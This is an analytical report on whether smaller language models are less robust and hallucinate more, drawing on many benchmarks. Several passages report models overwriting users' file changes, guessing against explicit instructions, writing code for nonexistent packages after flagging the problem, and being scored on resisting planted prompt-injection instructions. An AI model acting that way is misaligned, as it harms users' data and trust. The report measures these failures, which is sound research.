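GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school-level maths problems that developers have used for years, and copies can end up in training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of questions made to check whether models had overfitted to GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Several model families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

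Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic in the same year. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants, which the researchers took as evidence that language models don't really reason.

That conclusion was too strong. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original questions, and after adjusting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. But with only 100 original questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so some real drops could have gone undetected.

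The eight affected models all have 9 billion parameters or fewer, but the study included no models above 30 billion, so it can't show that larger models avoid the problem. It does show that small models can fail for different reasons. Microsoft's Phi-2 no longer did worse on the variants when it wrote code to do the arithmetic. Google's Gemma 2B improved on them when the prompt made it list the known quantities before solving the problem.

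Newer results on the same test also show modest drops. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.3 points when the models answered directly and 1.4 points when they reasoned step by step, though the Llama model's score with reasoning rose by 5.9 points.

A better test of size comes from Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, who rewrote 248 problems in nine languages. The hardest version changes the names and numbers and adds an irrelevant sentence, for instance about an uncle who brings apples to a character who sells eggs. The table gives accuracy on the original and hardest versions:

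| Model | English | Odds divided by | Nine-language average | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.5% → 61.3% | 3.7 | 48.9% → 32.1% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.7% → 76.5% | 3.9 | 66.3% → 49.4% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% → 77.6% | 6.3 | 71.6% → 54.6% | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.6% → 78.8% | 5.8 | 67.0% → 52.3% | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.4% → 90.6% | 2.8 | 79.1% → 70.4% | 1.6 |

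All three Gemma models lose about 17 points in Xu and colleagues' averages, although Xu and colleagues write that the drop gets worse with size. The loss shrinks from 34% to 24% of the original score as the models get larger. The odds factor is also about the same at every size, so a larger Gemma model is more accurate but not more robust.

The gpt-oss models behave differently. They start with nearly equal scores in English, but the smaller one loses nearly 17 points and the larger one fewer than six. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the English problems with new names lowered the smaller model's score by 7.2 points and the larger one's by 2.3. Changing only the numbers lowered their scores by 6.7 and 2.9 points. Eight worked examples raised the smaller model's score on problems with new numbers and an irrelevant sentence from 80.6% to 86.8%, so a better prompt can reduce the weakness. The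 models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might also narrow the gap.

Across model families, size predicts very little about how far scores drop. In English, Llama 3 70B lost 31 points on the hardest version and GPT-4.1 lost about 17, but Qwen3 32B lost only three.

### Memorised questions or weak generalisation

A model can score lower on new questions because it had memorised the old ones. In that case, the original score overstated the model's ability, and the new score is a better estimate. A model can also score lower because it learned a method that works only on familiar kinds of problems.

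Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops in accuracy on GSM1k, which is evidence of memorisation. But even the most overfitted model families could solve many of the new problems, so memorisation explains only part of their ability.

Models can also do well on a familiar test by using shortcuts, without having seen the questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied this with MNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open a second. They deleted every noun, which leaves many items that people find difficult or impossible to label. They then calculated how much of each model's advantage over random guessing survived:

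share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

OLMo 3's 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models were trained on the same data, which makes it easier to compare them by size. On MNLI, the smaller model kept 68% of its advantage and the larger kept 70%. On ANLI, a set of questions written to fool language models, they kept 14% and 19%. The larger model was 10 points more accurate on the unaltered ANLI questions, so its size improved its accuracy much more than its robustness.

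Memorisation doesn't explain why both models kept so much more on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the previous version, and found the first sentence of only 21% of MNLI items. For two of the three parts of ANLI, the figure was above 70%. They also wrote or collected 368 new items that could not have been in any model's training data. All eight language models in the study kept more of their advantage on new items in the style of MNLI than on new items without its usual clues, such as "not" in a contradiction.

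High robustness is not always good, because these models could often guess the label without the information they should have needed. The larger OLMo model did this about as much as the smaller one.

Chess can also be used to separate memory from generalisation, because a chess program can grade a model's moves even in positions nobody has played. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss (2026) found that performance fell steadily as positions became less familiar. Newer models were better overall but had improved much less on unfamiliar positions. The study compared model generations, not sizes, so it doesn't show whether more parameters would help.

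### Familiar problems told as stories

In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from two maths tests, MATH-500 and the harder AIME, as stories. The simpler version keeps the mathematics the same but might turn a variable into the output of a part in an energy system. A harder version hides some of the conditions. For example, a story might state that 300 different pairs of indicator lights are possible, leaving the model to work out that there are 25 lights.

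Their results cover six sizes of Qwen3, including the 1.7-billion model, which they list as 1.5 billion:

| Qwen3 size | MATH-500: original → story | Odds divided by | AIME 2024: original → hidden conditions | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.4% → 42.6% | 2.2 | 7.9% → 0.4% | – |
| 1.7B | 84.1% → 67.4% | 2.6 | 46.2% → 12.5% | 6.0 |
| 4B | 90.9% → 78.8% | 2.7 | 70.4% → 34.6% | 4.5 |
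| 8B | 91.0% → 81.0% | 2.4 | 73.8% → 42.9% | 3.7 |
| 14B | 92.6% → 81.9% | 2.8 | 80.0% → 50.8% | 3.9 |
| 32B | 92.1% → 82.7% | 2.4 | 81.2% → 57.1% | 3.2 |

On MATH-500, the story divides the odds of a correct answer by between 2.2 and 2.8 at every model size, with no trend. The raw drop falls from 20 points for the smallest model to nine for the largest because the smaller models start lower.

A very low original score can have the opposite effect, because the model has few points to lose. On the simpler AIME 2024 stories, the 0.6-billion-parameter model lost only 1.7 points, but its original score was just 7.9. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) similarly warns that a model with a low original score isn't robust merely because its score holds up or rises on the altered questions.

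Hidden conditions hurt smaller models more, even after allowing for their starting scores, probably in part because errors accumulate. A model that works out each hidden condition correctly 95% of the time gets three in a row right 86% of the time, but at 80% per condition, this falls to 51%. But the problems are harder as well as less familiar, so part of the gap reflects ordinary mathematical ability. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, and the trend was weaker on AIME 2025, where the odds factors were 4.2 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.9 for the 32-billion one.

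Most of the errors came from setting up the mathematics incorrectly. Training on story problems improved the models' scores but left a sizeable drop.

### Typos, broken words and other languages

*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) added typos to GSM8K:

| Model | Clean text | With typos | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.9% | 58.2% | 4.0 |
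| Gemma 3 12B | 91.1% | 74.0% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.9% | 57.3% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.5% | 75.0% | 2.3 |

The larger Qwen3 model was clearly more robust than its starting score would suggest, but the larger Gemma model was only slightly more robust than its own would suggest. Stray punctuation did much less damage and never lowered any of the four models' scores by more than 5 points.

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the unusual tokens that typos create by giving models correctly spelt GSM8K questions with every character as a separate token. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 24.0% for Qwen3 0.6B and from 85.3% to 58.6% for Qwen3 1.7B, which cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of more than four in both cases. It fell only from 90.9% to 86.4% for the 4B model and from 95.6% to 93.0% for the 32B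 model, which cut the odds by a factor of about 1.6 in each case. Nearly all the benefit of size therefore came between 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3 4B also lost slightly fewer points than Llama 3.1 70B, so model family mattered too.

Changing the language of a test lowers scores substantially, but the drops are mostly in line with the models' original scores. OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models on MMLU and on professional translations of it. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b fell from 90.0% in English to 62.4% in Yoruba, and gpt-oss-20b fell from 85.3% to 50.1%. The smaller model lost about 8 points more, but the odds of a correct answer fell by similar factors, 5.4 for the larger model and 5.8 for the smaller. In French, the odds fell by factors of 1.6 and 1.4, so the smaller model held up slightly better relative to its starting score.

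### Conflicting instructions and users' data

An assistant may also receive instructions that conflict. The company that runs it can set rules in a system message, developers can add their own, and a user may then ask for something those rules forbid. OpenAI trained both gpt-oss models to give system messages priority over developers' messages, and developers' messages priority over users'. It then tested whether they did so, with these results (1 is a perfect score):

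| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system message confidential | 0.832 | 0.881 |
| Follow the system message over a conflicting user message | 0.780 | 0.639 |
| Withhold a phrase, as the system message requires | 0.912 | 0.793 |
| Withhold a password, as the system message requires | 0.965 | 0.947 |
| Withhold a phrase, as the developer requires | 0.909 | 0.661 |
| Withhold a password, as the developer requires | 1.000 | 0.946 |

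The larger model did better on five of the six tests. But OpenAI's o4-mini also beat gpt-oss-120b on five of the six, which suggests that training has a large effect. There are no matching scores without a conflict, so these tests can't show effective robustness.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports related tests for three models, from the flagship Sol to the cheapest, Luna. Two tests check whether the model ignores instructions planted in material it reads while working, such as search results. Another checks whether it completes its task without overwriting a user's changes to the files it is working on.

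| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions planted in connected services | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Ignore instructions planted in search results and function outputs | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Avoid overwriting the user's data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoid overwriting and complete the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Price tier makes little difference to how well models resist planted instructions, and the mid-priced model does best on the harder test. Scores differ much more between generations than between price tiers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 on the harder test, well below even Luna.

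Overwriting gets worse from the top tier to the bottom. Among runs without overwriting, Sol completed the task in 53%, Terra in 46% and Luna in 44% (the last row divided by the one above). Terra therefore trails Sol mainly because it completes fewer tasks, while Luna trails Terra mainly because it overwrites more of the user's data.

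## Do small models give more false answers to factual questions?

Small models know fewer facts than large ones, but they don't always give more false answers, because the number of false answers also depends on how often a model abstains. Some developers have trained small models that abstain on most questions they can't answer, while others have released small models that almost always guess. The evidence in this section comes from short questions that models answer from memory, without a search tool.

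### The gpt-oss models

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, which has about four thousand questions, and on PersonQA. Both models did worse than o4-mini. OpenAI wrote that it expected this because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

That explanation contains two separate claims, one about what small models know and one about what they do when they don't know. OpenAI's overall error rates mix the two, and conditional rates help to separate them:

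| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% | 94.0% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 69.9% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 63.0% |

OpenAI published the figures for right and wrong answers, and the other two columns are calculated from them. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b did not correctly answer 100 − 16.8 = 83.2% of the questions. It answered 78.2% wrongly, so its conditional rate is 78.2/83.2 = 94.0%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate is 91.4/93.3 = 98.0%. The PersonQA rates are calculated in the same way.

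On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's overall error rate is 13 points higher than gpt-oss-120b's, but its conditional error rate is only four points higher. Most of the 13-point gap comes from missing knowledge. If gpt-oss-20b had kept its own accuracy but guessed only as often as gpt-oss-120b when it didn't know the answer, it would have answered 87.7% of the questions wrongly (93.3% × 0.940), compared with 78.2% for gpt-oss-120b. Missing knowledge thus accounts for 9.5 points of the gap, and extra guessing for the remaining 3.7.

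On PersonQA, the two effects work against each other. If gpt-oss-20b had guessed as readily as gpt-oss-120b, it would have answered 59.1% of the questions wrongly, 10 points more than the larger model. It abstained more often, which narrowed the gap by about six points. OpenAI's first claim, that smaller models know less, holds on both tests. Its second claim holds for overall errors on both tests, but on PersonQA the smaller model was less inclined to guess.

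A user who receives an answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong. On PersonQA, this share is 53.2/(15.5 + 53.2) = 77% for gpt-oss-20b and 62% for gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model was more cautious, but its answers were still less trustworthy because it attempted many questions that it couldn't answer.

Both models also abstained far more often on PersonQA than on SimpleQA, so a conditional rate from one test is a poor guide to the same model's behaviour on another.

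### Smaller GPT-5 models made fewer errors

In the GPT-5 family, the largest model gave the most false answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports SimpleQA results for three sizes of its reasoning model, again without web access. The last three columns follow from the published figures, which OpenAI rounded to whole percentages:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional rate | Wrong share of answers given |
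|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% | 74% |

The mini and nano models answer far fewer questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking, but they abstain on more than half the questions and so make fewer errors overall. OpenAI's earlier small model, o4-mini, almost never abstained on the same test, so small size alone does not explain their high abstention rate.

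Kalai and colleagues argue that it may be easier for a small model to identify the questions it can't answer. For example, a model with no Māori can respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer. But small models don't always abstain when they can't answer correctly. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b tried to answer 98% of the questions, though it got only 6.7% of all the questions right.

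Fewer false answers also don't make the mini model the better choice. Suppose that a right answer is worth one point, a wrong answer costs *k* points and an abstention counts for nothing. The average scores per question are then:

- gpt-5-thinking: 0.55 − 0.40*k*
- gpt-5-thinking-mini: 0.22 − 0.26*k*

The mini model scores higher only if *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer, is more than about 2.4. Both scores are then well below zero, so a user would do better to ask neither model. If the penalty is low enough to make either model worth using on these questions, the larger model scores higher. The smaller model's lower error rate is therefore not a reason to choose it, though its price and speed could be.

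### How AA-Omniscience works

OpenAI's SimpleQA and PersonQA results cover few developers. The broadest comparison comes from AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues built at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science, engineering, mathematics, the humanities and the social sciences.

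An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. It then removed or revised any that were ambiguous, too easy or dependent on the wording of one document. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

The tested model gets no tools or background text. The prompt names the topic and asks for only the answer. It also tells the model to make clear if it doesn't know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer. This matters when comparing models, since a model that guesses anyway is going against an explicit instruction.

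A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, grades each answer. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades agreed with human graders' more closely than those of three other models, including GPT-5. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The four possible grades work like this:

- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partly correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough.
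- "28.0" is incorrect.
- "I'm not certain" is not attempted.

The grading prompt also counts a hedged guess as not attempted. For example, a model is graded as abstaining if it answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been one of two philosophers. A model's conditional rate can therefore fall just because it phrases its guesses differently.

With *c* correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the main score is

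Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so answering raises a model's score on average only when it has a better than even chance of being right. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

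The way Jackson and colleagues selected questions may make the gap between small and large models look smaller than it is. They tested candidate questions on models from several leading laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. Dropping questions that large models find easy removes some of those on which they have the clearest advantage over small models. Jackson and colleagues also note that using GPT-5 to write the questions could favour OpenAI's models.

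### Accuracy follows size, but guessing does not

Among open models, whose parameter counts are public, Jackson and colleagues found a clear link between total size and accuracy. In their launch article, the most accurate of these models were two very large ones, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1. But larger models did not consistently have lower conditional rates, so size was a poor predictor of Omniscience Index scores. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 scored higher on the index than other models of its size and some larger ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less, with a conditional rate of 51%.

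The closed models vary even more. The table adds Gemini 3 Pro, whose results come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded accuracy and conditional rate, and the final one ignores partly correct answers:

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of right and wrong answers |
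|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 44% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's cheapest tier, answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5, but it also gave fewer than half as many false answers. It abstained or gave a partly correct answer on about 62% of the questions. When it committed to an answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5, so its lower number of false answers came from committing less often. Haiku scored higher than GPT-5 on the Omniscience Index, but both scored below 0, the score a model would get by never answering.

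Gemini 3 Pro had the highest conditional rate in the table but gave fewer false answers than GPT-5, because it answered many more questions correctly and had fewer left to guess at. Developers can reduce false answers by adding knowledge or by training a model to abstain, and the two methods had produced very different models by late 2025.

The conditional rates seem to depend more on the developer than on the price tier. Anthropic's Haiku had a much lower rate than the more expensive Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, both at 48%. At Google, however, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same 88% rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, slightly above that of Gemini 3 Pro.

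These companies rarely publish parameter counts, so their models can't show how closely accuracy follows size. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis took Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy as a sign that the model is very large. That guess is reasonable given the pattern in open models, but counting it as further evidence for the pattern would be circular.

### The current leaders

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

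Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard has different leaders for each measure:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score (the renamed Omniscience Index) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Conditional rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 66%. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.1's net score of 46 means it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is 22/32, or about 69%, of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and conditional rate imply an accuracy of about 59%, with about 5% of all questions answered wrongly. Fable 5.1 therefore answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon gives less than a quarter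 as many false answers.

Small models remain far behind large ones on knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, has an accuracy of about 17% on version 1.1, a quarter of Fable 5.1's score.

### Do larger models avoid fewer questions?

The idea that larger models guess more is older than these tests. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. They gave the models sums, anagrams, science questions, text-editing tasks and geography questions (for example, which city within 27 km of Toronto has the most people). Each question came in 15 wordings. They sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, and estimated how hard people would expect each question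 to be.

Zhou and colleagues found that larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers but avoided far fewer questions, and gave wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. The conditional hallucination rate, incorrect/(avoidant + incorrect), is the share of responses without a correct answer that were wrong rather than avoidant. It rose as models grew. Errors also increased with question difficulty, while avoidance mostly did not.

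To separate size from post-training, Zhou and colleagues looked at the base models alone. Among these, the share of wrong answers rose considerably with the amount of computation used in training. Training computation depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so this comparison does not isolate size. Post-training also had a large effect, as post-trained versions of the same models avoided answering much less often and made many more errors.

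Part of the apparent caution in the smallest models was probably incompetence. Zhou and colleagues counted any response that did not answer the question as avoidant, including the irrelevant text that base models often produced. A model that responds with irrelevant text hasn't recognised the limits of its knowledge. As models learned to reply in the expected form, some of these responses would have become wrong answers even if the models' tendency to guess had not increased.

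The change still matters to users, because they can tell when a reply is irrelevant. But when Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, the participants often accepted wrong ones as correct. They were reliable only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

In an online supplement, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still answered questions that were too hard for them. These hand-picked examples can show that the problem persists, but not how common it is or whether it grows with model size.

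On later benchmarks, larger models in some families still abstain from fewer questions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 5% of the questions, compared with 52% for the mini version and 58% for nano. Anthropic's larger models also had higher conditional rates than Haiku on the original AA-Omniscience. In Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 generations, the cheaper models guessed about as readily as the expensive ones. The larger gpt-oss model abstained less than the smaller one on PersonQA but more on SimpleQA.

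These models all had extensive post-training, so their abstentions are more likely to be deliberate than those of the base models from 2020. Gemini 4 Carbon is the clearest evidence that broad knowledge and caution can go together. It probably stores far more facts than any small model, yet it gives a wrong answer to only about one in nine of the questions it doesn't get right.

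## Do small models make up more in code, documents and long answers?

Small models usually make up more than large ones in these tasks, but the gap varies widely. Extra size helps a lot in recognising the subject of a question or a proven impossibility, but much less in detecting that a software package doesn't exist or that a document doesn't contain the answer. In long answers, errors increase faster in larger models relative to their starting level, but larger models still make fewer errors overall.

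### Impossible code and invented packages

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy. Some asked for things a theorem rules out, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named something plausible that doesn't exist, such as the JavaScript package "express-fastrouter". A third group contained traps such as misspelt package names.

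The requests in the first two groups have no right answer, so they test whether a model recognises the problem and declines. The researchers also wrote 91 similar requests that a model could fulfil, to catch models that refuse too often. Only one of the 1,547 responses to these was a wrongful refusal.

Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels 94% of the time. It counted a response as a hallucination if the model wrote the code anyway, even after warning that the request might be impossible. The table gives hallucination rates by model size. The last column covers only packages for JavaScript (from the npm registry) and for the language Rust:

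| Model size | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | npm and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The odds of hallucinating fall by a factor of 11 from the smallest group of models to the largest on theoretical impossibilities, but by a factor of less than five on nonexistent packages and features. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, invented details for all 22 of the nonexistent npm and Rust packages.

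A likely reason is that textbooks state what is impossible, so a model can learn it as a fact, whereas no text states that "express-fastrouter" doesn't exist. To notice that the package is invented, a model must know the real packages well enough to treat an unfamiliar name as a warning. The results for misspelt names fit this explanation: across all 17 models, a misspelt name led to a hallucination 14% of the time, compared with 94% for invented npm packages. Attackers can exploit these hallucinations by registering the made-up name and waiting for someone to install their code.

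The table overstates how much size alone helps. The four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, while the five largest are from 2025 or 2026. Dasu and colleagues also compressed the models with up to 32 billion parameters to four bits per parameter but ran the larger ones at full precision.

Comparisons within a family give mixed results. Qwen2.5-Coder's overall hallucination rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion, with both models compressed. But gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger model did slightly better on requests involving theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on those involving nonexistent packages and features (80% against 79%). Some small models also did very well, such as Gemma 4 31B, which had an overall rate of 29%, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

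In 19% of the hallucinated responses, the model pointed out the problem and then wrote the code anyway, so some of the failures are not due to ignorance. This share was 4% for two of the oldest 7B models and 29% for the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the request. Requests for an example for "our internal docs" produced hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language. Each request used only one wording, so part of that difference may come from the requests themselves.

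MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, was the only large model that resisted nonexistent packages and features fairly well, with a rate of 31%. But it used up its output limit without answering on 28 of the 361 prompts, including eight that had a solution. With a limit eight times higher, it still didn't answer five of the 28.

### Recognising the subject and getting the details right

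*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a model can go wrong about a real subject. Its software picks subjects at random from Wikidata, a knowledge graph that stores facts as links between things, such as a person and a birthplace. The model is then prompted to write an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific facts. For the actor Robin Williams, for example, these are his occupation, place of birth and children.

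The software first sets aside abstentions. It then compares the answer with the subject's Wikipedia description, using both meaning and shared words. An answer that is too different counts as a failure to recognise the subject. If the answer passes, the software checks the three facts one by one. This gives two rates:

- recognition failures = answers about the wrong thing / answers attempted
- detail errors = wrong or missing facts / facts checked

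Large proprietary models had about a fifth the rate of recognition failures of open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters (11.91% against an average of 54.75%). The difference in detail errors was smaller, with the proprietary models' rate about half that of the open models (roughly 27% against 52%).

One plausible explanation is that training texts repeat what a subject is more often than they repeat details about it. Most texts about an actor make clear that he is an actor, but few list his children. A model can therefore learn what a subject is from far fewer texts than it needs to learn each detail. This explanation doesn't address how many such details a model with a given number of parameters can store.

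The test also understates how much the accuracy of details improves with model size. It checks details only for subjects the model recognises. For small models these are probably the better-known subjects, while large models are also checked on obscure ones. If every fact counts as wrong when a model doesn't recognise the subject, the small models get about 22% of the requested facts right when they attempt an answer, and the large ones about 64%.

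The main comparison mixes size with differences between developers. Individual results allow a fairer one:

| Model | Abstained | Recognition failures | Detail errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 37.9% | 10.9% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.9% | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.9% | 22.7% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |

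The pattern holds in the Llama and gpt-oss families. GPT-5 mini is an exception because it abstains on half the questions, much as it does on short factual questions. But abstaining isn't enough on its own, since the smaller gpt-oss model abstained even more often and half of the answers it gave were still about the wrong thing.

The first check agreed with human judgment 79% of the time and the second 88%. The second also counts omitted facts as errors, so some "detail errors" are not false statements.

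### Questions that a document cannot answer

Companies often give a model the documents it needs so they don't have to rely on its memory. Small models can still invent answers when a document doesn't contain what the user asks for. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured this across 35 open models and 172 billion tokens.

Roig's software fills a database with made-up facts and then uses templates to turn them into documents. Because the database holds every fact in the documents, the software can mark answers without another language model. Some questions deliberately ask about a person or thing that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a document leaves out, so any specific answer to them is made up.

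These are the results with 32,000 tokens of documents. The fabrication rates are for whichever of four randomness settings suited each model best:

| Model | Facts found when present | Trap questions with a fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 39.98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 49.50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 26.51% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 57.44% |
| Qwen3 4B, 2507 version | 88% | 25.30% |
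| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 27.48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83% | 20.63% |
| Qwen3 32B | 91% | 21.03% |
| GLM 4.5 | 98% | 1.19% |

Finding a fact and noticing that it is missing are different abilities. The 70B Llama model found many more facts than the 8B one but also fabricated more answers. In the Qwen3 family, fabrication fell sharply between 4B and 14B parameters and then stopped falling. A later version of the 4B model fabricated less than half as often at the same size, so much of the original model's weakness came from its training.

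Roig concludes that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size does. The Llama results support that, and the 405B Llama model fabricated slightly more often than the newer 4B Qwen model. But all seven models with rates below 10% have at least 80 billion parameters, and no small model had a rate below 20%. Most of those seven are GLM or MiniMax models, and the study tested no small models from either family, so it can't show whether their training would work as well on a small model.

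Most models did worse with longer documents, though again not in order of size. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 70% at 200,000. At that length, the newer Qwen3 4B fabricated on 26% of the trap questions, the second-lowest rate among 11 models. It was still a poor choice for such long documents, because it answered only about half of all questions correctly and 8% to 13% of its responses fell into endless repetition.

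### Long answers from the GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 models

When a model writes a long answer from memory, the prompt doesn't dictate which facts to include. OpenAI tested such answers with LongFact, a set of prompts for detailed answers about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and FActScore, a set of prompts for biographies. It used its o3 model to list every factual claim in each answer and check them online. The error rate is the share of claims that are false.

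OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* charts the results without web access, and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* charts them with it. Each cell gives the rate without and then with web access:

| Model | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1%, 0.7% | 1.4%, 0.8% | 3.7%, 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9%, 0.6% | 1.8%, 0.8% | 3.7%, 1.0% |
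| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9%, 0.9% | 3.1%, 1.9% | 7.8%, 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9%, 4.5% | 7.9%, 5.1% | 24.2%, 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3%, 3.1% | 9.6%, 4.1% | 37.7%, 5.1% |

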